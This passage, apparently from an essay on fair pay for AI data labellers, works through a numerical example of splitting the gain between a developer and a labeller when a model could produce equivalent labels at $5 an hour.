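They may disagree again if a model can do the work cheaply. Suppose it can produce equally good labels for the equivalent of $5 an hour. Hiring the labeller at $2 now saves the developer only $3 an hour, and at $6 the model would be cheaper. Since the labeller could earn $1.50 elsewhere, splitting the remaining gain equally would put the rate at $3.25. If that doesn't cover the labeller's basic needs, the developer can pay more than the labels are worth to it, offer a wage that some critics will still call exploitative, or not hire the labeller.
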